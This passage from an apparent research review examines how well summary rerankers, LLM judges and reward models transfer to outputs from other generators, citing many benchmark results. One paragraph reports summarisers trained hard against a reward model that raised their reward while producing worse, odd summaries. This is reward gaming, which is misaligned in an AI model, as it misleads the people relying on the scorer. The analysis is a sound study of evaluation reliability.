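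Replacing ROUGE with a language-model judge has a similar risk. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that such judges rarely chose a human summary over a generated one, and that most favoured generated summaries more strongly when these had less in common with human ones. This bias might do little harm in a pool from a single summariser, which contains no human summaries. But a judge that favours the less human-like of two candidates would produce labels that disagree with both ROUGE and the readers.

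Human comparisons are the most direct check. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) describes a public collection from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarisation, with about 177,000 usable comparisons of two summaries, nearly all of Reddit posts. The summaries come from 81 sources, including people and models of various sizes and types. Some comparisons pair two samples from the same model and others pair samples from different models, so researchers could use them for both single-generator and mixed pools. Two candidates per document are enough to measure pairwise accuracy, but too few to measure recall or a meaningful oracle gap. For newer generators, researchers would have to collect comparisons themselves, for instance by showing raters the summaries that $f_A$ and $f_B$ choose wherever the two rerankers disagree. They would need several raters per document, because in Goyal and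 colleagues' study all three raters agreed that GPT-3 was best for fewer than 30% of the articles.

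## What happened when summary rerankers were given another summariser's candidates

Nobody seems to have published a full table showing how summary rerankers trained on each of several models' outputs perform on every model's outputs. The direct evidence is a few tests from 2021 and 2022, run mostly to answer other questions. The transferred reranker beat its baseline in most of these tests. But only one test replaced one fine-tuned summariser with another on the same dataset, and the gain there was a third of a ROUGE-1 point.

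### From BART to PEGASUS

Liu and colleagues tested Refactor on another summariser's candidates on XSum as a by-product of its two-step training. The first step normally trains Refactor on combinations of the article's own sentences. Copied sentences make poor summaries on XSum, so Liu and colleagues added 16 summaries per article that BART generated with diverse beam search. After this step, Refactor had not been trained on any PEGASUS summaries, but choosing among PEGASUS's top four beam-search candidates for each test article raised ROUGE-1 from 47.12 to 47.45. After the second step, which trained Refactor on PEGASUS's own candidates, ROUGE-1 was lower, at 47.32.

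The comparison is too weak to show that training on another summariser works better than training on the test generator, even though the results were better. Refactor had already learned from BART when it started on PEGASUS, so no version learned from PEGASUS alone. PEGASUS also generated the second-step candidates for articles whose references it had already been trained on, so they differed from the test candidates. BART's candidates presumably had the same fault, but there were four times as many per article and they were probably more varied. Liu and colleagues suggest that the BART data were already enough. They did not test BART's summaries and the copied sentences separately on XSum, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

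The differences are also small. The oracle scored 51.51, so Refactor closed 7.5% of the gap between PEGASUS's default output and the oracle after the first step and 4.6% after the second. Liu and colleagues mark gains as statistically significant on CNN/DailyMail but not on XSum. These results show little more than that training on BART's outputs did no visible harm on a dataset where rerankers gain little anyway.

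A year later, Ravaut and colleagues trained SummaReranker on PEGASUS's candidates and, separately, on BART's, with the same articles, decoding methods and half-split. They could have run a better test, without further training, by letting each reranker choose from the other summariser's candidates. However, they report results only for each model's own reranker, and the only change of generator they tested was from half-trained to fully trained copies of the same model.

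### From copied sentences to written summaries

On the other datasets, Refactor's first step uses only combinations of sentences from the document. Moving from these to BART's summaries is in one respect a bigger change than swapping one summariser for another, because BART can rephrase the document or get a fact wrong within a sentence, and the first step includes no examples of either.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for four such tests, with the XSum result for comparison. GSum is a version of BART that receives extra guidance about what to include. The BERTScore column gives the scores from choosing the candidate most similar to the source document, with no training for summarisation. Refactor uses a trained version of the same matching procedure, so the difference between the two columns roughly shows how much the first training step added.

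| Test generator and dataset | Default | BERTScore | Refactor, first step only | Refactor, both steps | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 44.26 | 44.50 | 44.78 | 45.15 | 47.22 |
| GSum, CNN/DailyMail | 45.93 | 45.84 | 45.88 | 46.18 | 47.37 |
| BART, PubMed | 43.42 | 43.64 | 43.58 | 43.72 | 45.23 |
| BART, WikiHow | 41.98 | 41.77 | 41.97 | 42.12 | 43.00 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 47.12 | 47.13 | 47.45 | 47.32 | 51.51 |

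The clearest success is with BART on CNN/DailyMail, where the first step alone gave a statistically significant gain of 0.52 points. Liu and colleagues also trained a version only on BART's own candidates, making it a true own-generator reranker, and it scored 45.05. Refactor's first step thus retained 66% of the own-generator gain without training on any BART summaries. The figure falls to 58% when the baseline is a random choice among BART's four candidates, because that scored 44.40, slightly better than BART's own first choice.

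With GSum, the first step did not help. It lowered the score from the default's 45.93 to 45.88, while the own-generator reranker raised it to 46.11. GSum and BART share an architecture and a dataset, but GSum's candidates left only half as much room for improvement. The best of its four candidates scored 1.44 points above the default, compared with 2.96 for BART. Refactor apparently learned from copied sentences to recognise large differences in content, and GSum's candidates may have differed too little for that to be useful.

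The first step added little or nothing on scientific papers from PubMed and instructions from WikiHow. After it, the reranker scored slightly below the untrained BERTScore on PubMed and essentially the same as BART's default output on WikiHow. In all four tests where the first step used only copied sentences, further training on the test generator's candidates raised the score by 0.14 to 0.37 points. The only exception is XSum, where the first step included another summariser's outputs.

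### Nineteen unfamiliar systems

Liu and colleagues also tested the first-step Refactor, without further training, on the outputs of 19 existing CNN/DailyMail summarisers. They grouped the systems into bins one ROUGE-1 point wide and ran a separate test within each bin. Each candidate pool contained one summary from each system in the bin, so the baseline is the bin's best single system.

| Systems' average ROUGE-1 | Number of systems | Random pick | Best single system | Refactor | Oracle |
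|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39–40 | 3 | 39.88 | 39.98 | 40.45 | 45.28 |
| 41–42 | 8 | 41.44 | 41.89 | 43.20 | 50.14 |
| 42–43 | 3 | 42.10 | 42.27 | 43.38 | 47.37 |
| 43–44 | 2 | 43.58 | 43.97 | 44.07 | 47.60 |
| 44–45 | 3 | 44.58 | 44.68 | 45.29 | 50.29 |

Refactor beat the best single system in all five bins, by 0.10 to 1.31 points. Always choosing the same system can't have produced this result, so Refactor must have learned something about individual summaries. The gain does not shrink steadily as the systems get better, but the bins are hard to compare because they hold different numbers of systems.

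However, the test is less demanding than it looks, because several of the 19 systems, including REFRESH and BanditSum, build their summaries from the article's own sentences. These extractive summaries are similar to the candidates in Refactor's first training step. The results don't show separately how often Refactor chose an extractive summary or how well it ranked the abstractive ones.

Refactor succeeded less often when Liu and colleagues widened the bins. A pool combining BART (44.26), GSum (45.93) and Refactor's own extractive summaries (44.13) shows why. The first-step Refactor scored 45.27 on this pool, 0.66 points less than always choosing GSum's summary. After training on pools from the same three systems, Refactor reached 46.12. Some of that improvement may reflect a learned preference for GSum, which would not help with a new set of systems.

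### From PEGASUS to GPT-3

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues tested a much larger change of summariser. They took PairReranker and SummaReranker, both trained on the outputs of fine-tuned summarisers, and applied them unchanged to summaries from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. For CNN/DailyMail, the rerankers had been trained on summaries from PEGASUS. GPT-3 wrote 15 candidates for each of 1,000 test articles at a temperature of 0.9. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and higher values give more varied text.

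| Choice among GPT-3's candidates | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Share of the ROUGE-1 oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average candidate | 37.96 | 15.51 | 34.39 | 0% |
| SummaReranker | 39.62 | 17.13 | 36.12 | 22% |
| PairReranker | 40.41 | 17.44 | 36.79 | 33% |
| Oracle | 45.46 | 22.83 | 42.04 | 100% |

PairReranker gained 2.45 ROUGE-1 points on GPT-3's summaries and SummaReranker gained 1.66, and both also improved ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Jiang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but the larger gain is unlikely to be due to chance. If scores had a standard deviation of 12 points and the two scores compared for each article were uncorrelated, the standard error of the gain over 1,000 articles would be only about half a point. GPT-3 is also very different from PEGASUS and was not fine-tuned on the dataset. At least some of what the rerankers learned from PEGASUS's summaries therefore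 works on GPT-3's.

Jiang and colleagues did not train a reranker on GPT-3's candidates, so it is unknown how much the rerankers lost by being trained on another model's candidates. If a reranker trained on GPT-3's candidates had closed 35% of the oracle gap, PairReranker transferred almost perfectly. If it had closed 60%, PairReranker lost nearly half of the possible gain.

PairReranker improved ROUGE-1 by 6.12% over PEGASUS's own first choice and by 6.45% over GPT-3's average candidate, so the similar figures don't show that it worked as well on GPT-3 as on PEGASUS. The average candidate is a fair estimate of what a user gets from one sample at the same temperature, but a user who wants a single good summary could set the temperature to zero. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that this gave better summaries than higher temperatures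 with models of a similar design. The gain on GPT-3 would probably be smaller if measured against a temperature-zero summary.

Jiang and colleagues' results on CommonGen, where a model must write a sensible sentence that uses a few given words, show how much the baseline can matter. The rerankers had trained on candidates from a model called T5. The scores below are CIDEr, a measure of overlap with several references:

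| Generator | Baseline | SummaReranker | PairReranker | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 15.48 (first choice) | 15.29 | 15.93 | 24.56 (15 beam-search candidates) |
| GPT-3 | 11.12 (average candidate) | 13.21 | 13.85 | 19.26 |

SummaReranker made T5's output slightly worse but improved GPT-3's by 19%, probably because T5's first choice is harder to beat than an average GPT-3 sample. The oracle gaps are similar in size, so they don't explain the difference, and training on T5 is unlikely to have prepared SummaReranker better for GPT-3 than for T5 itself. Rerankers also gained more on GPT-3 in Chinese-to-English translation. SummaReranker raised the BLEU score, another measure of word overlap, from 19.29 to 19.40 on its own generator and from 23.61 to 25.08 on GPT-3. PairReranker reached 20.36 and 26.29.

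Length could explain part of the CNN/DailyMail result. A reranker trained on PEGASUS outputs may have learned roughly how long a CNN/DailyMail reference is, and ROUGE gives higher scores to candidates of that length, whichever model wrote them. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the rerankers with a rule that chooses by length alone. If such a rule had closed 20% of the oracle gap, SummaReranker's 22% would show little benefit beyond choosing by length.

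The preference for short articles probably helped the rerankers as well. Jiang and colleagues preferred them because of cost and GPT-3's length limit. Both rerankers cut off the end of long articles, so they processed a larger share of these articles than of typical ones. The test may therefore overstate how well they would rank GPT-3's summaries across the whole dataset.

### What a score without reference labels can achieve

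Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking*, provide a rough yardstick for the GPT-3 results. Their method, SummScore, has no neural reranker to train. It adds up eight features of each candidate,

$$\text{SummScore}(C) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \theta_j F_j(C), \qquad \sum_j \theta_j = 1.$$

Three features measure word overlap with the source document and three measure similarity in meaning. The other two penalise repetition and a length far from the dataset's average. A search on validation documents sets the weights $\theta_j$ so that the chosen summaries resemble a substitute for the reference, such as the article's first three sentences. The search does not use human-written summaries.

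ChatGPT wrote 20 candidate summaries for each of 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, and reranking them with SummScore raised ROUGE-1 by 1.26 points, from 40.79 to 42.05. That is about half of PairReranker's gain on GPT-3 and three quarters of SummaReranker's. The comparison is rough because the generators, article samples and pool sizes differ, but it suggests that a good part of the trained rerankers' gains on GPT-3 didn't require learning from PEGASUS. Similarity to the article and to its opening may have been enough.

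Length alone seems a less likely explanation, though the evidence comes from a different generator, PEGASUS. Ravaut and colleagues tested each SummScore feature separately on candidates from PEGASUS without fine-tuning. On CNN/DailyMail, choosing the candidate closest to the average length raised the mean of the three ROUGE scores only from 26.99 to 27.07. Choosing by BERTScore similarity to the source raised it to 28.19, close to the full SummScore's 28.38. GPT-3's candidates may vary in length more or less than PEGASUS's, so the GPT-3 test still needs its own length baseline.

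XSum gave a much worse result, and it comes close to a real case of the reversal in the length example. With the article's first three sentences as the substitute reference, SummScore changed ROUGE-1 as follows:

| Generator on XSum | Default | SummScore | Mean relative gain over three ROUGE scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, not fine-tuned | 18.77 | 19.62 | 5.24% |
| ChatGPT | 30.48 | 27.97 | −10.34% |

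Selecting by the score gave better summaries from PEGASUS's candidates but worse ones from ChatGPT's. Ravaut and colleagues saw the same pattern with every other substitute reference they tried. They argue that XSum's references are very unlike sentences from the article, so choosing summaries closer to those sentences made ChatGPT's already good results worse, and that it helped PEGASUS only because its summaries were so poor.

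The experiment used the same features, method and dataset for each generator, but it searched for the weights separately, so it was not a strict swap. The result makes it plausible that a reranker trained on a weak summariser could learn to prefer candidates close to the source and then choose badly among a stronger summariser's candidates. It also shows why success on CNN/DailyMail is weak evidence of success with GPT-3 on XSum, which Jiang and colleagues did not test.

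Reranking still helped when the generator changed less. Ravaut and colleagues trained PEGASUS on the CNN/DailyMail summaries that SummScore had selected, then reranked the new model's candidates, for three rounds. Reranking added 1.45 ROUGE-1 points to the original model's score, then 2.07, 1.32 and 1.29 points to the scores of its three successors. Each successor was derived from the model before it, so this is closer to the change from half-trained to fully trained PEGASUS than to a change of model family.

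### Agreement with people instead of ROUGE

The summarisation studies so far used ROUGE both to train or tune the scorer and to judge its choices. Stiennon and colleagues instead trained a reward model on human preferences. They hired labelers to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, then trained two GPT-3-style language models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, to predict which summary the labelers would prefer.

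The reward model was trained on more varied summaries than any of the rerankers above. Its roughly 65,000 training comparisons included summaries written by people and by models of three sizes. Some of these models had learned to summarise only from human-written summaries, and others had been trained further to score highly on earlier reward models. Around 40% of the comparisons paired two summaries from the same model, which is the kind of comparison a reranker makes. However, all the models were closely related, so the training data did not cover different model families.

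Stiennon and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs of summaries from one summariser at a time, so recognising the better summariser could not improve their accuracy. The table shows how often each scorer agreed with a labeler. A supervised model is trained to imitate human-written summaries.

| Source of both summaries | Another labeler | Larger reward model | Smaller reward model | Longer summary | ROUGE |
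|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small supervised model, Reddit | 68.6% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Large supervised model, Reddit | 70.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Large model trained on human feedback, Reddit | 60.4% | 62.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% | 49.9% |
| Large supervised model, CNN/DailyMail | 66.9% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 62.4% | 55.2% |

In the first two rows, the larger reward model agreed with labelers almost as often on the final large supervised model's summaries as on the small one's, and about as often as the labelers agreed with each other. Only about 1% of the training comparisons involved the final large supervised model, and none paired two of its summaries. Changing the summariser's size within one family therefore seems to have reduced agreement very little.

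The reward model's agreement with labelers fell by more than seven points on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. Some of that fall was not due to transfer, because labelers also agreed with each other less often, though the estimate of their agreement, 60.4%, has a standard error of 5.9 points. The summariser had also been trained to raise its reward score, which should leave fewer of the obvious mistakes that the reward model can detect and more pairs that are hard for it to rank. There was no reward model trained on this summariser's own outputs to show how much of the loss was avoidable.

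ROUGE agreed with labelers on that model's summaries no more often than chance. A reranker trained on ROUGE labels could therefore appear to transfer well to that model without choosing summaries that readers prefer.

The CNN/DailyMail result changes two things at once, because both the documents and the summariser were new. At 66.5%, the larger reward model nearly matched the agreement between labelers, which Stiennon and colleagues describe as generalisation to news. But choosing the longer summary agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time. The reward model's advantage over this simple rule was about 13 points on the large supervised model's Reddit summaries and only 4 points on the news summaries. (The main text gives 62.4% for the smaller reward model on CNN/DailyMail. The full results give 64.8% for that model and 62.4% for length, so the text probably repeats the wrong figure.)

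Other tests confirm that the reward model tended to score longer summaries higher. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve existing summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions above the originals. When the improvement made a summary longer, the larger model scored it higher 89.2% of the time, about as often as human judges preferred it. When the improvement made it shorter, the model scored it higher 66.0% of the time, while people preferred it 76.2% of the time. So at least part of the model's success on news could come from a bias towards length that happened to suit the new data.

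The smaller reward model had also learned to favour summaries that end with a question, as summaries of the many Reddit posts asking for advice often do. When Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of embarrassing stories, where the question makes no sense, the smaller model preferred the original summary only 34.3% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the larger model. This cue comes from the kind of post rather than from a generator, but it shows that a scorer can learn shortcuts even from a large and varied set of human comparisons.

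Training summarisers harder and harder against an earlier version of the reward model changed the generator more drastically. At first, labelers liked the summaries better. With further training, the reward kept rising while the summaries got worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The final summaries were long and full of odd phrases, but still gave the rough gist of the post. Reranking a fixed set of candidates is much safer, because the reranker can only choose among summaries that are already written. However, a generator that repeatedly trains on its reranker's choices could get worse in the same way.

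### Checkers of factual consistency

A factual-consistency checker looks for statements in a summary that the source does not support. It could serve as a reranker by choosing the candidate with the fewest errors, and here too the errors depend on which model wrote the summaries. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) points out that a large proportion of the summaries in the usual test sets came from old models, such as a 2017 pointer-generator network. These models often made obvious errors that newer ones do not, so a checker could get a high overall score by catching mistakes that have largely disappeared.

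To address this, the paper combines nine sets of human-annotated summaries, groups them by summariser into old models, early Transformer models and more recent ones, and scores each checker separately on each group. Scoring rerankers this way would also be useful, because a reranker that mainly rejects garbled or contradictory candidates will look best on the weakest generators. The results for FactCC and DAE give some reason for concern, because both faithfulness metrics did worse than chance on faithful systems that copy little.

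Another problem arises if the checker is itself a generator. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) took factually inconsistent XSum summaries from several models and measured how often each model scored the reference higher than these summaries, including its own. Models did worst on their own summaries, which is unsurprising since they had given those summaries enough probability to generate them. In most combinations of scoring model and summarising model, the reference got the higher score less than half the time.

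A change of generator can help a language model that ranks candidates by the probability it assigns them, since it may detect another model's false statements more readily than its own. The finding doesn't directly apply to SummaReranker or PairReranker, which are trained on labelled candidates and don't write summaries. The test also didn't involve ranking several candidates from one generator.

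Language models prompted to check consistency have not solved the problem either. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) compared a wide range of summarisers and found that even small, older models such as T5-small and BART could write highly consistent summaries. The language models that judged consistency were not accurate enough to establish which summariser was best. Choosing between two candidates from the same summariser would usually require even finer distinctions.

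### Recent language models

BART, PEGASUS and GPT-3 are all several generations older than the models people now use for summarisation. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of a reranker trained on one modern language model's summaries and applied to another's, or at least none that is easy to find. Recent papers on ranking summaries have mostly studied related problems. Huang and colleagues trained and tested their length-control reranker on candidates from one summariser. *SCURank* ranks summaries from several language models to train a smaller summariser, so it concerns mixed pools rather than transfer from one model to another.

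*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), which summarises political perspectives from several documents, comes somewhat closer to this question. The paper compared existing metrics with human annotations and found that ROUGE and BERTScore measured coverage and faithfulness poorly. AlignScore, a learned measure of factual consistency, and scores from prompted language models did much better. Using the stronger metrics to choose among a language model's summaries gave better results than several prompting methods.

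This shows that existing scorers can be useful on newer summaries without a reranker trained for the purpose. It doesn't show whether a reranker trained on the same model's candidates would have chosen better, or whether one trained on a different model's candidates would have done as well. In the same experiment, training the language model on its own reranked summaries improved the results further, especially for faithfulness. That training changes the model that generates the candidates, so a reranker may have to work on a different model's outputs even if the system never switches to another company's model.

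## Reward models and judges on responses from other models

None of the experiments on summaries trained two rerankers of the same design, each on a different summariser's outputs, and had both choose from the same candidates. Researchers have run tests like this with fine-tuned judges and reward models, mostly on mathematics and general instructions. The most complete is the judge experiment by Singh and colleagues.

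### The judge experiment

The main experiment used the olympiad-style mathematics problems mentioned earlier, which come from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000. Each judge trained on responses from either three weak generators or three strong ones, and the strong ones solved roughly twice as many problems. For the two judges built on Mistral models, the weak generators were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the strong ones were Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. For the Llama judge, Mistral models replaced the two Llama generators. With three generators, each judge had more varied training data than a summary reranker trained on one model's outputs.

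Each training set had 70,000 pairs, and both answers in a pair came from the same generator. Each test set had 2,500 pairs, on questions that were not in the training data. A judge again had to be right in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

Singh and colleagues trained three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, as judges, each in three ways. GPT-4o first wrote several judgments of every training pair, each with an explanation and a verdict, and a judgment counted as right if its verdict matched the known answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate the right judgments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make a right judgment more probable relative to a wrong one. The third method trains the judge on the sum of the SFT and DPO losses.

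Let $J_W$ be a judge trained on weak generators' answers and $J_S$ one trained on strong generators' answers. $\mathrm{Acc}_W$ and $\mathrm{Acc}_S$ are the accuracies on test pairs from the two groups. The study defines four measures:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{FutureProof} &= \mathrm{Acc}_S(J_W) - \mathrm{Acc}_W(J_W)\\
\text{RefreshAdvantage} &= \mathrm{Acc}_S(J_S) - \mathrm{Acc}_S(J_W)\\
\text{BackCompatibility} &= \mathrm{Acc}_W(J_S) - \mathrm{Acc}_W(J_W)\\
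\text{CompatibilityShift} &= \mathrm{Acc}_W(J_S) - \mathrm{Acc}_S(J_S)
\end{aligned}$$

FutureProof and CompatibilityShift compare one judge's results on familiar and unfamiliar generators. RefreshAdvantage and BackCompatibility compare two judges on the same pairs. RefreshAdvantage therefore measures how many points a transferred judge scores below the equivalent of a reranker trained on the generator's own outputs.

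The accuracies on new mathematics questions, in percent, were:

| Judge | Recipe | $J_W$ on weak pairs | $J_W$ on strong pairs | $J_S$ on weak pairs | $J_S$ on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT+DPO | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
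| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT+DPO | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT+DPO | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

All nine judges trained on weak generators did worse on strong generators' pairs, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on strong generators' answers instead raised accuracy on those pairs by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With 2,500 test pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest of these differences mean little. (The main text credits the 7.6 points to Mistral-24B with DPO and concludes that larger judges benefit more. In the raw accuracies, the 7.6 belongs to Ministral-8B with SFT+DPO, and with DPO alone the two judges gained almost the same, 4.3 and 4.4 points.)

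The drop was smaller in the reverse direction. On pairs from weak generators, judges trained on strong generators scored 1.1 points lower on average than judges trained on weak ones, and they scored higher in three of the nine cases. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the older judge with the newer one even when the generators are old.

They repeated the experiment with two of the judges on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. The effects were smaller there:

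| Measure | Mathematics, range | Mathematics, average | MMLU-Pro, range | MMLU-Pro, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 | −1.8 to −0.1 | −0.9 |
| RefreshAdvantage | 0.3 to 7.6 | 4.1 | 1.3 to 4.4 | 2.7 |
| BackCompatibility | −3.3 to 2.1 | −1.1 | −0.2 to 1.4 | 0.7 |
| CompatibilityShift | −3.4 to 1.9 | −1.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 | −1.0 |

New questions had an effect of similar size. On the mathematics data, trained judges scored about five points lower on average on new questions than on fresh answers to questions they had trained on, even though the answers to the new questions came from the same group of generators. Untrained judges scored nearly the same on both sets, so the new questions were not much harder. The trained judges had probably memorised some of the solutions. A summary reranker could likewise remember what belongs in the summary of a training article,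 which is a good reason to keep training documents out of a transfer test.

### Unfamiliar generators or harder pairs

Pairs from strong generators may be harder for any judge, so a negative FutureProof value does not show that a judge struggles with unfamiliar generators. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests why these pairs may be harder. Weak generators often make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves. When a strong generator misses a case early in a solution, it tends to reason consistently from there, so the wrong solution looks sound.

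Harder pairs alone could explain the whole fall in scores, because the judges showed a similar gap before any fine-tuning. The three language models scored an average of 3.5 points lower on strong generators' pairs than on weak generators' pairs before fine-tuning, and 3.6 points lower after training on weak generators. The comparison is rough because the untrained judges were not far above chance.

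They can't explain RefreshAdvantage, which compares two judges on identical pairs. Its average of 4.1 points means that training on the wrong group reduced accuracy. Strong generators' answers may also be better training material whatever the test. In that case $J_S$ should also have been more accurate on weak generators' pairs, but on the mathematics data it was usually less accurate. Averaging over both test sets cancels any general advantage of one training set, and on that average, judges trained on the same group as the test generators were 2.6 points more accurate than judges trained on the other group. The difference was positive in all nine cases, from 1.1 to 4.4 points. On MMLU-Pro it was only about one point, and there $J_S$ was slightly more accurate on weak generators' pairs too, so better training material probably accounts for part of the RefreshAdvantage.

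The strong generators' pairs also stopped being harder once a judge had trained on such pairs. On the mathematics data, $J_S$ scored half a point higher on strong pairs than $J_W$ did on weak pairs. Apparently a judge can learn the signs of error in strong generators' answers, but does not learn them well from weak generators' more obvious mistakes.

A small test in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that following a single scorer can hide a loss in accuracy. The paper's reward models score recordings of interactions, and the test changed the policy that carried out the interactions. A model trained on recordings from a simple heuristic policy agreed with the preference labels 67.95% of the time on such recordings and 68.85% on recordings from an iterative policy. A model trained on the iterative policy's recordings reached 70.07% on that policy's recordings, about a point higher. The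 test used only one model per training policy, so this gap is weak evidence, but following only the first model would have missed it.

Most of what the judges learned did transfer. With the untrained judge as the baseline, $J_W$ retained 76 to 98% of the gain that $J_S$ achieved on strong generators' mathematics pairs in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, at 47%. Rerankers may retain a smaller share. An untrained judge can fail because its verdict changes with the order of the answers, and learning to ignore the order helps with any generator. A reranker that scores each summary separately is unaffected by order, so it would not gain from this kind of learning.

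Singh and colleagues also trained the DPO versions of $J_W$ further on strong generators' answers, and FutureProof improved for all three judges. For Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, it improved mostly because the judges got worse on weak generators' pairs. Their accuracy on strong generators' pairs barely changed, from 54.9% to 54.8% for Ministral-8B and from 65.4% to 66.1% for Mistral-24B. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly improved on those pairs, from 33.9% to 37.2%. The paper describes the remaining advantage of retraining from scratch as close to zero for the two Mistral judges, but the difference in raw accuracy is about four points for each.

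### Reward models trained on one model's outputs

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ran a similarly controlled test as part of a study of how reward models train language models. The generator was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The other responses came from UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts with answers from several models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human raters and labelled all the pairs, so the quality standard did not change with the generator. Razin and colleagues built five training sets from the same prompts and varied the share of prompts whose two responses came from Pythia. They then measured each reward model's accuracy on separate prompts:

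| Share of training prompts with Pythia's responses | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model trained only on other models' responses was 7.3 percentage points less accurate on Pythia's responses than the one trained on Pythia's own. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so it retained 54% of the Pythia-trained model's advantage over chance. In the other direction, the reward model trained only on Pythia's responses retained 50% of the advantage when tested on other models' responses. Both figures are much lower than most of the judges' figures.

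The results combine a change of generator with a change from mixed pools to single-generator pools. UltraFeedback pairs can come from two different models, so a reward model can learn to recognise the better model's responses, which does not help when Pythia generated both. Pairs from different models probably also differ more in quality, which would explain why the UltraFeedback accuracies are generally higher.

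A reward model trained on an even split between the sources scored only 2.0 points lower on Pythia's responses and 0.4 points lower on UltraFeedback's than one trained entirely on the source being tested. The total number of prompts did not grow, so the reward model apparently needed only some examples from each source.

*MASPRM* (2025) trained a reward model to guide a group of cooperating language-model agents through reasoning problems. The training data came from agents based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the transfer test replaced them with agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another family. Without retraining, the reward model improved accuracy by 8.7 to 13.0 points over a search guided by the agents' own probabilities. This is strong evidence that the reward model remained useful, but it does not show how much better one trained on the Llama agents would have been.

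### Two often-cited figures

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), cites two figures for what happens when a reward model scores another model's responses. One is a fall in accuracy from 72.3% to 65.69%, and the other is a loss of up to 7% for implicit reward models. Neither figure comes from a test that changed only the generator.

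The first comes from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They did use summaries, from the human comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, and a publicly available reward model based on DeBERTa. But they changed the responses by machine-translating the summaries from English into French, Spanish and German. The survey attributes the fall to replacing words at random, which was a separate experiment. Averaged over the three languages, the accuracies were:

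| Source text | Summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Changing the summaries hurt the reward model's performance more than changing the source text did. This suggests that the model relied mainly on the summary, so a new summariser could matter more than new documents. But translation is a poor stand-in for a new summariser. It changes nearly every word while keeping most of the content, whereas two English summarisers may share much of their wording and differ in what they include or get wrong. Translation errors could also make the preferred summary worse than the other, so that the original human preference would no longer be the right label.

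LeVine and colleagues also examined the reward model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its preferred summary. When they translated only the summaries, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 14.5 to 20.0 percentage points. When they changed words at random, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, and confidence caught up only when the text was close to nonsense. A reranker used on the outputs of a moderately different summariser could therefore be wrong more often but just as confident.

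The second figure, 7%, comes from *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024), which compared explicit reward models with implicit ones. Implicit models derive their scores from a DPO-trained model's probabilities and depend more on exact wording. Across five kinds of test, they did worse than explicit models by 3% on average and 7% at most. Only one of the five changed the source of the responses but not of the prompts. In that test, reward models based on Gemma-2B were trained on UltraFeedback and then scored answers that two versions of Llama-3-8B gave to other UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4 supplying the labels. The explicit model did better there too, but the 7% is not specific to this test.

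Both kinds of reward model lost far more than 7 points in some tests that changed both prompts and responses. The explicit Gemma-2B model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 77.5% on similar data to an average of 65.6% on five other datasets, and the implicit one fell from 74.8% to 62.0%. However, on one of the five, a collection of chatbot conversations with human votes, the explicit model scored 74.4%, about the same as a model trained on that collection (74.1%). UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs and the chatbot collection only 22,000, so a large and varied training set may have made up for the mismatch with the test data.

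### Accuracy on other models' outputs as a guide to training

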